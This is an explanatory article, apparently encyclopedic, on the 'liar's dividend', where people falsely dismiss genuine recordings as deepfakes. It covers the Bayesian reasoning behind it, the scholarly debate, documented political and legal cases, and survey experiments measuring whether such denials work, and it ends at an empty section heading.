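# The liar's dividend: how deepfakes let liars dismiss genuine evidence

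## What the liar's dividend is and why its size is disputed

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gets from falsely claiming that genuine evidence against them is fabricated. The evidence is usually a recording, and the person usually claims it is a deepfake, meaning audio, an image or a video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. For example, a minister recorded asking for a bribe can claim that software cloned the voice. Few people would have taken that claim seriously thirty years ago, but most have now heard of deepfakes. Some listeners may believe the minister and others may decide they cannot tell, and either reaction can be enough to keep the minister in office.

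The public mostly worries that people will believe deepfakes, rather than that they will dismiss genuine evidence. Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, mention robocalls during the 2024 American election that imitated President Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire residents not to vote. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, distinguishes two effects: fakes can promote false beliefs, and they can suppress true ones. The liar's dividend is an example of the second effect, and it can occur without an actual fake, as long as the audience knows one could exist. A measure against one error can worsen the other. For example, teaching people to distrust video protects them from forgers but also makes them readier to accept a liar's claim that a genuine video is fake.

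Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), named the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*, a survey of the harms that the technology might do, from blackmail to the sabotage of elections. They posted the paper online in July 2018 and published it in the *California Law Review* the following year. The draft referred cautiously to "what might be understood as" a liar's dividend, which became "what we call" in the published text. They discuss it last among the harms to society and describe it as "different in kind". Every earlier harm on their list comes about when a fake convinces people that something happened, whereas the liar's dividend involves falsely denying something that did.

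Chesney and Citron describe two ways in which deepfakes help a liar to deny the truth. The liar can forge evidence of innocence, which is risky wherever journalists or experts might expose the forgery, or can denounce the genuine recording as a deepfake. The term "liar's dividend" refers to the second method. They argue that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes, because people who have learned that videos can be faked will doubt genuine ones as readily as fake ones. They also expected liars to benefit because trust in traditional news sources was already falling, "fake news" had become a ready-made answer to damaging reports, and people who want to disbelieve something look for an excuse to do so. They illustrated this forecast with a hypothetical case and did not try to estimate how often the second method would work.

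### The argument as an inference

Writing the reasoning out as a calculation shows what it depends on. Let p be the chance, before any recording surfaces, that the event happened. Let r be the chance that a recording like this one would appear if the event did happen, and f the chance that one would appear if it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the belief that a viewer should hold after seeing the recording:

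belief = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If p and r are both 0.5 and convincing fakes are very rare (f = 0.005), belief is 99%. It falls to 83% when f is 0.1 and to 67% when f is 0.25. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured f for political recordings, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them. As convincing fakes become more common, even a genuine recording becomes weaker evidence to a reasonable viewer.

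The f in this formula is the viewer's own estimate, since viewers have no other. Education matters so much in Chesney and Citron's argument because a news report about deepfakes can raise f even when no new fakes are circulating. If the viewer's estimate is accurate, the lower belief is the correct response to a world with more forgers. But warnings can also push the estimate too high, and the viewer then doubts genuine evidence more than they should, which helps the liar.

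The effect also depends on what people believed before seeing the recording. A loyal supporter who initially gives the accusation a 10% chance of being true would reach 92% after seeing the recording if f is 0.005, but only 18% if f is 0.25. A critic who starts at 90% ends above 94% in either case. So most of the dividend comes from people who doubted the accusation but whom a recording would once have convinced.

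Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, do a related calculation and get much milder results. They estimate what share of the political recordings that pass a detector (software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made a file) is genuine. They assume that the detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, and that no recordings carry a signed record of their origin. The share is then 97% if one recording in ten is synthetic and 88% if three in ten are. The 88% is higher than the earlier 67% because it describes political recordings in general, most of which nobody would bother to forge. A liar needs to discredit a damaging recording of a well-known person, which is just what a forger would choose to make, so an average probably understates the doubt about it. Darapaneni and colleagues also concede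 that their model assumes voters update their beliefs on evidence, and that research on fake news suggests most voters do not.

### What the denial itself adds

So far the accused has not responded. They could give a plain denial ("it did not happen") or make a deepfake claim, which is a statement, true or false, that AI made the recording. Either response is further evidence, and its weight depends on who would offer it.

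Suppose that innocent people always deny the accusation, and that the odds that the event happened are 5 to 1 after a listener has seen the recording, which is the 83% case above. If only 40% of guilty people would deny it, and the rest would apologise or keep quiet, a denial lowers the odds to 2 to 1. If all guilty people would deny it, the odds stay at 5 to 1. A denial is evidence of innocence only because some guilty people won't make one, presumably because they fear being exposed.

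The same denial also does more for the liar when the recording is weaker to begin with:

| Chance that a recording would appear if the event did not happen (f) | Belief after the recording | Belief after a denial that 40% of the guilty would make |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 67% | 44% |

The same denial barely helps the liar in the top row, but in the bottom row it leads a listener who thought the accusation was probably true to think it is probably false.

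Overuse should weaken the tactic, because listeners should learn to ignore a claim that every guilty politician makes. But repeated deepfake claims may also persuade people that fakes are more common than they had thought. If these claims raise f from 0.1 to 0.25, the odds fall from 5:1 to 2:1 even when listeners give the latest denial no weight. Genuine recordings of other people lose credibility too, so little of the harm falls on the liar who caused it.

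In *The Liar's Dividend*, the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) distinguish two strategies for false denials. Informational uncertainty means appealing to how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, as when the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad answered an Amnesty International report with "You can forge anything these days". Oppositional rallying means blaming opponents or the media and calling on supporters to stand by the speaker, as when Jim Fouts, an American mayor, accused his opponents of releasing "phony tapes" to spoil a Martin Luther King Day ceremony.

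Claims of informational uncertainty argue almost directly for a higher f. Oppositional rallying fits the formula less well. It can raise f by naming someone with a motive to forge, but it can also give supporters a reason to stay loyal while they privately accept that the recording is real. Schiff and colleagues allow for this possibility. In their experiments, both strategies raised support after written reports of scandals and mostly failed against video, but belief in the scandal did not consistently fall when support rose. A politician can therefore gain a dividend that the formula does not capture, because it tracks only belief.

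### Two views of how much has changed

The alarmed view is that recordings are losing their power to settle disputes. Chesney and Citron warn that when the public can no longer trust what it sees and hears, truth becomes a matter of opinion, and power passes to those whose opinions are most prominent. The philosopher Don Fallis makes the concern more precise in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). He uses the philosopher Brian Skyrms's account, on which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that receiving it changes the event's probability, and concludes that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. In the worked example, the recording carries 0.99 bits in favour of the event when f is 0.005, 0.74 when f is 0.1 and 0.42 when f is 0.25. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. According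 to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), which reported his argument, people trust video partly because faking it used to take a lot of time and money, which was never true of a sketch or a spoken statement.

Regina Rini goes further than Fallis. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, her critic Habgood-Coote (2023) considers her paper the clearest account of the threat. Rini argues that recordings have served as a backstop for what people tell one another, because they let anyone check a particular statement and give speakers a reason to be truthful whenever they might be recorded. If she is right, counting false claims that a recording is a deepfake will understate the damage, because the count will miss what people now dare to do because they assume they could deny it later.

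Habgood-Coote disagrees with this account. Rini treats watching a video as something close to seeing the event for oneself, whereas Habgood-Coote argues that it has always meant relying on a social practice, with norms for how people shoot, edit and publish recordings and penalties for those who break them. He quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who observed that digital tools made photographs easy to alter without causing a catastrophe, because among people who use photographs as evidence, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished". In the formula, then, f varies with the source of the video. An anonymous clip never deserved much trust, but a clip from a broadcaster with a reporter in the room has a low f, which cheap software does little to change.

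Habgood-Coote supports this with history. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold photographs of "spirits" that he had made by multiple exposure, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later the portraitist Eugène Appert restaged atrocities of the Paris Commune with actors, pasted in the heads of real Communards and sold the results as prints and postcards. Newspapers went on touching up and compositing photographs for decades. Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote says this changed because news photographers built a professional identity around accuracy and turned "faker" into an insult. He thinks deepfakes make an already imperfect practice somewhat worse, but that anyone who calls this a catastrophe would have to say the same about most of the history of photography.

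Habgood-Coote's historical examples are good evidence that trust in recordings can survive easy forgery. They are weaker evidence about the liar's dividend, because they involve forgers who fooled people rather than guilty people who escaped by claiming that real evidence was forged. The recovery of trust also depended on newspapers, which chose which photographs to publish and could fire photographers who faked them. Chesney and Citron stress that this arrangement has broken down, since anyone can now reach a mass audience without an editor. Habgood-Coote's modern counterpart is an encouraging but much smaller precedent, a 2014 campaign in which Black Twitter users exposed accounts that were impersonating Black people.

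Part of his case is out of date. He took the clumsy fakes of 2022, such as a video of Volodymyr Zelensky with his head off-centre on his neck, as a sign that convincing ones were hard to make. Diamantis and colleagues instead assume "deepest fakes", which cost nothing to produce and which no test can tell from genuine recordings. They argue that even these would present courts with no new kind of problem, because witnesses have always been able to lie at no expense. Courts cope by letting each side attack the other's evidence and by giving jurors the context they need to judge it, and jurors can learn to treat video the same way.

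A defender of Rini's view could accept nearly all of this and still be worried. If recordings become no more trustworthy than testimony, courts will manage as they did before cameras, but cases that pit one person's word against another's will lose the evidence that might have decided them. The argument about courts is also harder to extend to politics than Diamantis and colleagues suggest. A voter who sees a clip and its denial on a phone doesn't have the opposing lawyers, rules of evidence and weeks of scrutiny that a trial gives a single tape.

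Both camps accept that easily made fakes weaken a recording that has no other evidence to support it. They disagree about how many important recordings lack such support, and about whether liars can exploit this. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) still describe the dividend as "hypothetical", despite the press attention. Evidence could help settle some of this, including whether people who falsely called a real recording fake have got away with it, and whether such claims change minds in experiments when the audience has seen the recording. A further question is whether technical proof of a recording's origin would shrink the dividend or whether, as Habgood-Coote argues, the main task is to repair the practices and institutions that people rely on when they decide what to believe.

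## Politicians and litigants who called recordings fake

Identifying a real case of the liar's dividend means establishing that the recording was genuine and that the person who called it fake benefited from doing so. Several public cases meet the first condition. The second is much harder to check, because nobody can know how that person would have fared after an apology or a plain denial.

### Denials of genuine recordings

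The best-documented case predates the word "deepfake". In secret recordings that surfaced from December 2016, a man who sounded like Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, insulted disabled people, Black people and women. According to *Warren Mayor Jim Fouts still denies it's his voice* (Hutchinson, 2017), Fouts told a reporter that the recording was "a manufactured, engineered tape" that somebody could have made with Adobe software.

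The evidence against Fouts is stronger for some tapes than for others. The person who recorded the first one, about disabled people, gave a local television station the complete original. ClickOnDetroit's *Fouts tape is not phony, experts say* reported that an audio forensics firm, Primeau, examined the recording and its metadata (the data in a file about how and when it was made) and concluded that nobody had altered it. The tapes about women and minorities came from a different source, who supplied no originals, so the experts could only compare voices. Primeau put the likelihood that Fouts was the speaker on a later tape at 99.3%, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Newly released recording alleges Warren Mayor Fouts threatened to shoot former chief*. Fouts had already admitted that he was the speaker on a similar recording of threats against former city employees.

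Politicians at every level of government called on Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, to resign. Detroit's mayor, Mike Duggan, said that if the tapes were forged, Fouts could easily report the forgery to the state police and offer them samples of his voice, and that he should resign if he would not (CBS News, *Jim Fouts, mayor of Warren, Michigan, denies making racist, sexist comments*). Warren's city council voted down proposals to ask for an FBI investigation, to hold its own inquiry and to urge the mayor to take a polygraph test, and some members blamed the "rigged media" (Motor City Muckraker, *Warren City Council lets Mayor Fouts off the hook, blames media*, 2017). Motor City Muckraker had itself published some of the tapes.

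In a deposition in August 2019, Fouts refused to say whether the recordings were authentic, according to the journalist Steve Neavling, who used to run Motor City Muckraker. A false denial can be perjury under oath but carries little risk when made to a reporter, so his refusal to answer in the deposition is more informative than his statements to the press.

Three months later Fouts won a fourth term with 57% of the vote. He credited better city services and new development in struggling neighbourhoods, according to Michigan Public's *Fouts wins fourth term as Warren mayor* (2019). The result cannot show that the denial saved him, because residents may have voted for him because they believed him, because they thought the tapes were real but did not care, or because they liked the new civic centre. A year later an even larger majority voted to limit mayors to twelve years in office, as Michigan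 Public's *Warren voters approve 12 year term limit for mayor* (2020) reported.

Donald Trump's best-known deepfake claim was about a video that spread in September 2025, which showed somebody throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs window at the White House. His press team told several news outlets that it showed a contractor doing regular maintenance. Hours later Trump told reporters that the video had "got to be fake", because the windows are sealed and weigh about 600 pounds each. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) quotes Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that the shadows were physically consistent, the flags moved naturally, and there was no watermark, the hidden signal that some AI generators put in their output. The press team's explanation is probably better evidence that the video was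 real than the missing watermark, since plenty of AI video carries none.

Trump gained nothing visible from calling the video fake. It threatened nobody's career, and he may have believed that the White House windows do not open, since Michelle Obama had made the same complaint in 2015. The talk-show host Stephen Colbert ridiculed him that evening, as Smith (2025) reported in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*. People remember the episode for what Trump said next, which described the tactic accurately even if he was joking: "If something happens really bad, just blame AI."

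In May 2025, an Associated Press crew in Hanoi filmed French president Emmanuel Macron at the door of his plane as his wife pushed him in the face. French media reported that his office, the Élysée Palace, first dismissed the footage as AI-generated, then confirmed the next day that it was real and described the couple as "having a laugh", according to Michigan Public's *A video of the French president's wife shoving him went viral* (2025). Agence France-Presse, in a report carried as eNCA's *'Just joking': Macron denies dispute with wife, blames disinformation*, also said the office first denied that the images were authentic. The denial was unlikely to succeed because the news agency had shot the footage itself, and it gave journalists a second story to report. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, later asked what happens when democratic governments start using AI to question real events.

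In Ghana, the camp of the politician Matthew Opoku Prempeh dismissed a video of him as fake. The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, run by the video-focused human rights organisation WITNESS, sent the file to outside experts, who unanimously found no evidence of AI manipulation. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), writing for WITNESS, report that his camp did not respond to the findings. Each team of experts argued partly that no generator could then produce a full body from several angles with lips, sound and hands in sync. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it weakens with every new generation of video models, and experts who rely on it will need other grounds.

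### Claims that nobody has settled, and one that was partly true

On the day of Trump's remark about the window, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, questioned a video that the Trump administration had released. It showed a speedboat bursting into flames in what the administration described as an American strike that killed eleven members of a Venezuelan gang. Ñáñez wrote on Telegram that AI had very likely produced the video, and cited its "almost cartoonish animation". AM 920 The Answer's *The president blamed AI and embraced doing so*, another Associated Press story, reports his claim without establishing whether the video is authentic. The case also fits the definition of the liar's dividend poorly, because the government that carried out the strike was proud of the footage, and Ñáñez was disputing an adversary's account rather than evidence of his own misconduct.

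In 2023 Donald Trump accused the Lincoln Project, a group that campaigns against him, of using AI to make him look bad in an advertisement that showed him stumbling over his words. The group told the Associated Press that it had not used AI. Its denial alone doesn't prove that the clips were real, but anyone with access to the original broadcasts could compare the two.

After protests over living costs turned into rioting and looting in French cities, Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, blamed migrants and Islamists. Speaking in Doha on 21 October 2026, Macron complained that foreign leaders were exploiting the riots for their own election campaigns. Agence France-Presse interpreted his remarks as criticism of Trump and Netanyahu for comments that followed misinformation such as AI-generated videos, in a report published in Japanese as AFPBB News' *マクロン氏、仏暴動を自らの選挙運動に利用する外国首脳を非難*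 (2026). Macron said that people had seen "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". He did not specify the images or explain how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026).

AI-generated images of the protests did circulate. Enikos' *Οι AI φωτογραφίες από τις διαδηλώσεις που έκαναν τον γύρο του κόσμου* (2026), a Greek report, lists a protester dressed as the Pink Panther, a half-naked elderly couple and Palestinian flags beneath the Eiffel Tower. But the violence was real, and genuine footage of crowds stoning police vehicles drew millions of views. *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) therefore stops short of accusing Macron of dismissing real footage, and faults him for not saying which images he meant. Because he named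 none, nobody could check his claim, and a viewer who wants to disbelieve a genuine clip of looting can assume that he meant that one.

### Genuine videos that people refused to believe

Widespread doubt also hurts people who are telling the truth. Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. When his government released a New Year's address in which he looked stiff and strange, opponents alleged it was a deepfake. A week later, soldiers seized the state radio station in a coup that failed within hours. Forensic examinations later found no sign of manipulation in the video. There is little evidence that the false deepfake claim caused the coup, though writers on deepfakes often say it did. The soldiers said the address had deepened their doubts about Bongo's ability to govern, and a genuine video of a sick man could do that even if nobody suspected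 AI.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead. He gave a video briefing on 12 March, and people shared a blurred still in which he seemed to have six fingers. Fact-checkers showed that the extra finger was part of his palm. Grok, the chatbot built into X, nevertheless told users that the footage was AI-generated and cited the six fingers (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*). On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself ordering coffee in a Jerusalem café and holding up both hands. Viewers objected that the coffee should have spilled and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. Grok labelled this video a deepfake too.

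Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, explains how the American fact-checking site PolitiFact verified the café video:

1. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit, which gave a second source for the event.
2. PolitiFact compared the room with a video that a design studio had published in September 2025, and the beams and shelves matched.
3. GetReal Security, a detection company that Farid co-founded, analysed the sound and the picture and found no sign of AI.
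4. Two researchers at Northwestern University, V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione, got mixed results from their own analysis, but established that the date on the screen was in 2026.

The first, second and fourth steps did not require a deepfake detector. They tie the video to a place and a date through details a forger would have had to get right or people who would have had to take part in the lie. The detectors' results were less consistent. WITNESS sent the same file to three more expert teams, and Chowdhury reports that some of their tools flagged odd pixels around the coffee cup. The experts attributed these to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and judged the video very likely authentic.

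Chowdhury concludes that this "did not matter" because people online had already made up their minds, but the evidence does not establish that. A monitoring tool counted 218,580 appearances of the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" across six platforms in nine days. Such a count includes posts mocking or correcting the rumour, and it cannot show how many readers believed it. The episode does show how much work it can take to defend one genuine video. Netanyahu posted three more clips, appearing in the last with the American ambassador, and specialists on several teams spent days examining a video of him drinking coffee. A villager who filmed an airstrike would not have the same help in proving the footage genuine.

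False claims that a recording is fake can also harm ordinary people. According to Gizmodo, newspapers called a woman the "deepfake cheer mom" after a teenager falsely accused her of manipulating a video of the girl vaping. The video was real, but the woman had become notorious around the world as a forger.

### How courts decide who must prove what

In 2023, Tesla was defending a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and the plaintiffs wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements. These included a widely covered public interview from 2016 in which he claimed that Tesla's cars could drive themselves more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers opposed the questioning, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes and that they could not vouch for the recordings. According to Gizmodo, the judge called the argument "deeply troubling". She objected that it would let any famous person say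 whatever they liked in public and disown it later. In a tentative ruling, she ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

Guy Reffitt was the first person to stand trial over the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021. His lawyer suggested to the jury that some of the recordings in the case might be deepfakes. But Reffitt's son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the attack, testified against him, and the jury convicted Reffitt on every count in March 2022.

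Both arguments failed because other evidence supported the recordings. A court has a harder decision when no other evidence supports a recording. If merely suggesting that it is fake forces the other side to prove it genuine, defendants will routinely do so. But if the defendant must first prove that the recording is fake, a real victim of forgery who has neither the original file nor money for an expert can't defend themselves. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, compares the tactic to older defences, such as the claim that a virus put the illegal files on the defendant's computer. Investigators learned to test that claim in cases involving child abuse images, but have done less work on claims that a recording is a deepfake.

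Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what the party says it is. A witness who was present can usually supply that. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), for recordings alleged to be AI fabrications. The party making the allegation would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. If it did, the other side would have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. In May 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment, partly because courts had seen few such disputes.

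*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) proposes how the International Criminal Court should handle "synthetic doubt", its term for any objection that a piece of digital evidence may be the work of AI. Such an objection can help the party that raises it even if the judges never accept it, because it can delay the trial and force the other side to hire experts. Under the proposal, the party offering a recording first explains where it came from and how it was kept, in more detail if the recording is decisive than if it is background. The objector must then give a concrete reason to doubt that recording, such as an editing history that conflicts with the account of its origin. It is not enough to say that videos can be deepfaked, or that the file lacks a signed record of its origin, since most footage from war zones has none. The judges order a closer review only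 after the objector gives such a reason. The review may involve expert evidence or disclosure of the original file.

The proposal appears to conflict with the court's founding treaty, which forbids placing any "onus of rebuttal" on the accused. Dashti answers that the accused would have to state a reason for the objection but not prove it, and that failing to state one would not change the prosecution's burden. He adds that judges should not reject an objection as vague when the other side holds the files needed to make it specific. This seems fairer to a poor defendant than the American draft, which demands evidence at the outset, but it also makes lying easier for a well-advised defendant. Copies that have passed through messaging apps often lack metadata and show signs of compression, which a competent lawyer can use to make an objection sound concrete. The court's judges have yet to rule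 on a deepfake objection, so nobody knows how well the scheme would work.

### How often it happens

People alarmed by this trend point to how widely the claim that a recording is fake has spread, from a city hall in Michigan to presidential palaces. Farid contrasts the present with 2016, when Trump made an apology of sorts for the "Access Hollywood" tape, in which he boasted of touching women without their consent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Associated Press that people caught on tape once "had to own it". Fouts is a counterexample, because he did not own up to his tapes, which emerged about two months after Trump's, before the public had heard of deepfakes.

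Sceptics reply that most of these denials collapsed quickly. The Élysée's lasted about a day, Trump's own staff had contradicted him before he spoke, and Tesla's argument made matters worse for Musk. Among the proven false claims here, only Fouts's coincided with a clear political success, which has other explanations. But a list of proven cases leaves out the most successful liars, because when a false claim works perfectly, nobody establishes that the recording was genuine and the case is recorded as unresolved. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* reports a possible example described by Sam Gregory, the director of WITNESS. In a walkie-talkie conversation that his experts could not prove real or false, a military leader appears to call for the bombing of civilians. If the recording is real, the commander has benefited from the kind of doubt that Chesney and Citron described.

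Counts would help more than anecdotes, but the available ones don't show how often people falsely dismiss damaging recordings as fake. Agunwa and Cobbinah report that in a third of the cases that reached WITNESS's response force in 2024, politicians were trying to discredit authentic material by falsely calling it AI-generated. That is good evidence that the tactic is no longer rare. But journalists and activists send the force only material that they cannot resolve themselves, so the figure describes difficult disputes, not damaging recordings in general. The British charity Full Fact reports in *What's the harm?* (2026) that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything it checks. This figure counts fakes that people passed off as real. Such fakes make later deepfake claims sound more plausible, but the figure does not show how many of those claims are lies.

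Forecasts of such denials have also outpaced documented cases. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), Stanford law professor Nate Persily said before the 2026 American midterm elections that the main danger was bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake, but the article's examples are all AI-generated campaign advertisements.

To measure whether alleging fakery helps politicians, a researcher would need to collect every damaging and genuine recording of a politician over some period, including those whose subjects apologised or kept quiet, and compare what happened to the politicians who alleged fakery with what happened to the rest. That comparison would still leave out the money human rights groups spend on authenticating footage, whether or not anyone ever calls it fake. Gregory told Chowdhury that these groups now have footage of abuses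 authenticated before anybody has challenged it, because they expect a challenge.

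## Whether calling a recording fake works: the experiments

In an experiment, unlike in a real case, researchers can present the same scandal to everyone, choose at random which response each person reads, and compare the resulting opinions of the politician. Schiff and colleagues did this in five online surveys of 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They used real offensive remarks by four former politicians, two from each party. Some participants read a transcript of the remark, and others watched a clip of about ten seconds.

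In four of the surveys, participants then saw either no response or an invented statement in which the politician called the evidence false. In the statement, the politician either claimed that nobody can tell what is true nowadays (informational uncertainty) or blamed opponents and appealed for support (oppositional rallying). Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

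### Denying a written report

Both statements raised support for politicians whose remarks participants had only read. Across the four surveys, support was 0.17 standard deviations higher after the appeal to uncertainty than after silence, and 0.21 higher after the appeal to supporters. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary between people, and it lets researchers compare studies that use different scales. In political psychology, 0.2 counts as a medium effect. In the February 2021 survey, 44% of participants who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who read a denial.

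The denials made people neutral more often than supportive. The online supplement, *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"*, breaks the answers down by party. Among independents in one of the November 2022 surveys, the share unwilling to support the politician was 53% after silence and 35% after the appeal to uncertainty. The share willing to support the politician was only five points higher after the appeal, at 21%, and the neutral midpoint accounted for most of the difference. Neutrality may be enough for an incumbent, since an undecided voter is less likely than an angry one to turn out for the challenger.

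Blaming opponents worked best on the politician's own side, with a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, but it also produced a gain of 0.17 among supporters of the other party. Schiff and colleagues had expected it to work mainly on the politician's own side. The denials did not backfire with either group.

It is less clear whether people believed the denials. The earlier surveys asked participants whether they believed "the story about the politician", and the denials did not significantly change their answers. But the question was ambiguous, because after a denial "the story" could also mean the politician's version. One November 2022 survey instead quoted the words and asked whether the politician "really said" them. Belief was 44% when the politician stayed silent and 35–36% after a denial. So denials probably do create some doubt about the facts, although this rests on one survey.

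These are the best-supported findings on the liar's dividend, but they come from experiments in which participants read a transcript without a recording. The politician called the story false and misleading but did not allege a deepfake.

### Denying a video

Two of the surveys also tested both strategies with video, and only one of the four tests found a gain in support. In February 2021, neither strategy raised support, and the difference in effect between text and video was statistically significant. In November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but appealing to uncertainty again had no significant effect. These results fit the argument from Bayes' rule that a denial helps a liar less when the evidence is stronger.

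Sceptics can fairly conclude that video still held people to account in 2022, but the results don't rule out a modest dividend. When support is measured without donations, the estimated effect of the appeal to uncertainty on video in November 2022 is 0.06, with a margin of error of about 0.10 either way (*Supporting Material*). So the true effect could be nothing, or as large as the average effect on text. Combining the two strategies, as the researchers originally planned, gives a statistically significant gain of 0.11 against video in the same survey.

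Any of three differences between the surveys could explain why blaming opponents worked against video only in the second. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first survey to 8% in the second. The second survey also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger. Finally, its participants were more attentive, with 96% passing both attention checks, compared with 44% in the first.

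The comparison between text and video has a flaw, which Schiff and colleagues acknowledge. To accept the excuse they read, participants who watched the clip had to believe that someone had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake, while those who read the transcript had to believe only that a report was wrong. Some of the advantage of video may therefore come from the excuse being less plausible.

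A German experiment found a much larger effect on video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel collected the data for *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* in early 2024 from 182 people, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of an American politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring their words during a speech, and read that the politician had allegedly been drunk. Half then read an invented apology, and the other half a claim that the video was a deepfake.

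Participants who read the deepfake claim rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.4 and Comey's at 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read the apology rated both at about 3.0. The difference is roughly one standard deviation, several times larger than any effect in the American surveys. The deepfake claim also made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. For Phelan, the average rating was 5.2 on a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated.

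Grohmann and colleagues suggest that familiarity partly explains why their results differ from the American ones. Participants found half of the American clips somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have encountered before. The Germans had probably never seen Phelan or Comey, and had no party loyalty or vote at stake. By 2024 they had also heard much more about deepfakes than Americans had in early 2021. All of these differences plausibly matter, but probably less than the choice of comparison.

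### Claiming fakery, denying and apologising

Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and a plain denial in an October 2021 survey of 2,996 people, using only written reports. The appeal to uncertainty produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology. It also produced 0.06 more than the plain denial, but that difference was not statistically significant. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09, so the advantage over a denial could be zero or as high as 0.15.

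The comparison with a plain denial matters most for judging whether deepfakes have changed politics. Politicians could always say "it did not happen", and if that works about as well as alleging fakery, most of the dividend is much older than AI. But the researchers point out that plain denials may themselves work better now, because audiences already have fakery in mind without the politician mentioning it. A single survey cannot test this, and there is no earlier version of the experiment from before deepfakes to compare it with.

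The table shows which comparisons the two teams made.

| Evidence | Response compared with the claim of fakery | Gain from the claim, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Text, United States, 2021–22 | Silence | 0.17 (uncertainty), 0.21 (blaming opponents) |
| Text, United States, October 2021 | Apology | 0.10 |
| Text, United States, October 2021 | Plain denial | 0.06, not significant |
| Video, United States, February 2021 | Silence | No significant gain |
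| Video, United States, November 2022 | Silence | 0.14 (blaming opponents), no significant gain (uncertainty) |
| Video, Germany, early 2024 | Apology | About 1.0 |

Neither team compared a deepfake claim with a plain denial after a video, so the German study cannot separate what politicians gain by alleging a deepfake from what they lose by apologising. There is reason to think the apology explains much of the difference. Participants rated whether the politician was competent, reliable and effective, and somebody who has just apologised for appearing drunk in a legislature will do badly on all three. The American surveys dealt with offensive remarks, which are less direct evidence of incompetence.

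The German data also suggest that believing the video was fake was not the main cause. This belief accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings. Even that estimate is uncertain, because liking the politician's answer may have made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated. Participants who had read Phelan's apology still rated the video at 4.1, slightly past "undecided" towards manipulated, although he had in effect confirmed that it was real. The experimenters had defined deepfakes for them just before asking, which may have been enough to make them suspicious.

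Grohmann and colleagues defend using an apology as the comparison. Before deepfakes, they argue, a politician caught on video could not feasibly deny the incident, so the customary response was to apologize. On this view the whole gap counts as a dividend, because deepfakes gave guilty politicians an alternative to confessing. This argument is reasonable but leaves out the politicians who said nothing and waited for the story to pass. The researchers themselves recommend adding a group that sees no response.

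A Dutch experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the word "deepfake". Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a European commissioner, promoting the European Union's climate plan. Some then read a fabricated fact-check that called the video either inaccurate or a deepfake made by "the climate lobby". Both versions reduced the video's credibility by similar amounts compared with no fact-check. People found the deepfake accusation less credible than the accusation of inaccuracy.

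The more dramatic accusation was no more effective than the ordinary one, which supports the sceptics. It is alarming that a real video was so easy to discredit and that the damage was still measurable three days later, but support for the climate plan did not change. The experiment also differs from a politician's denial, because the accusation seemed to come from a neutral checker and the video showed no wrongdoing.

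### Doubt before anyone denies anything

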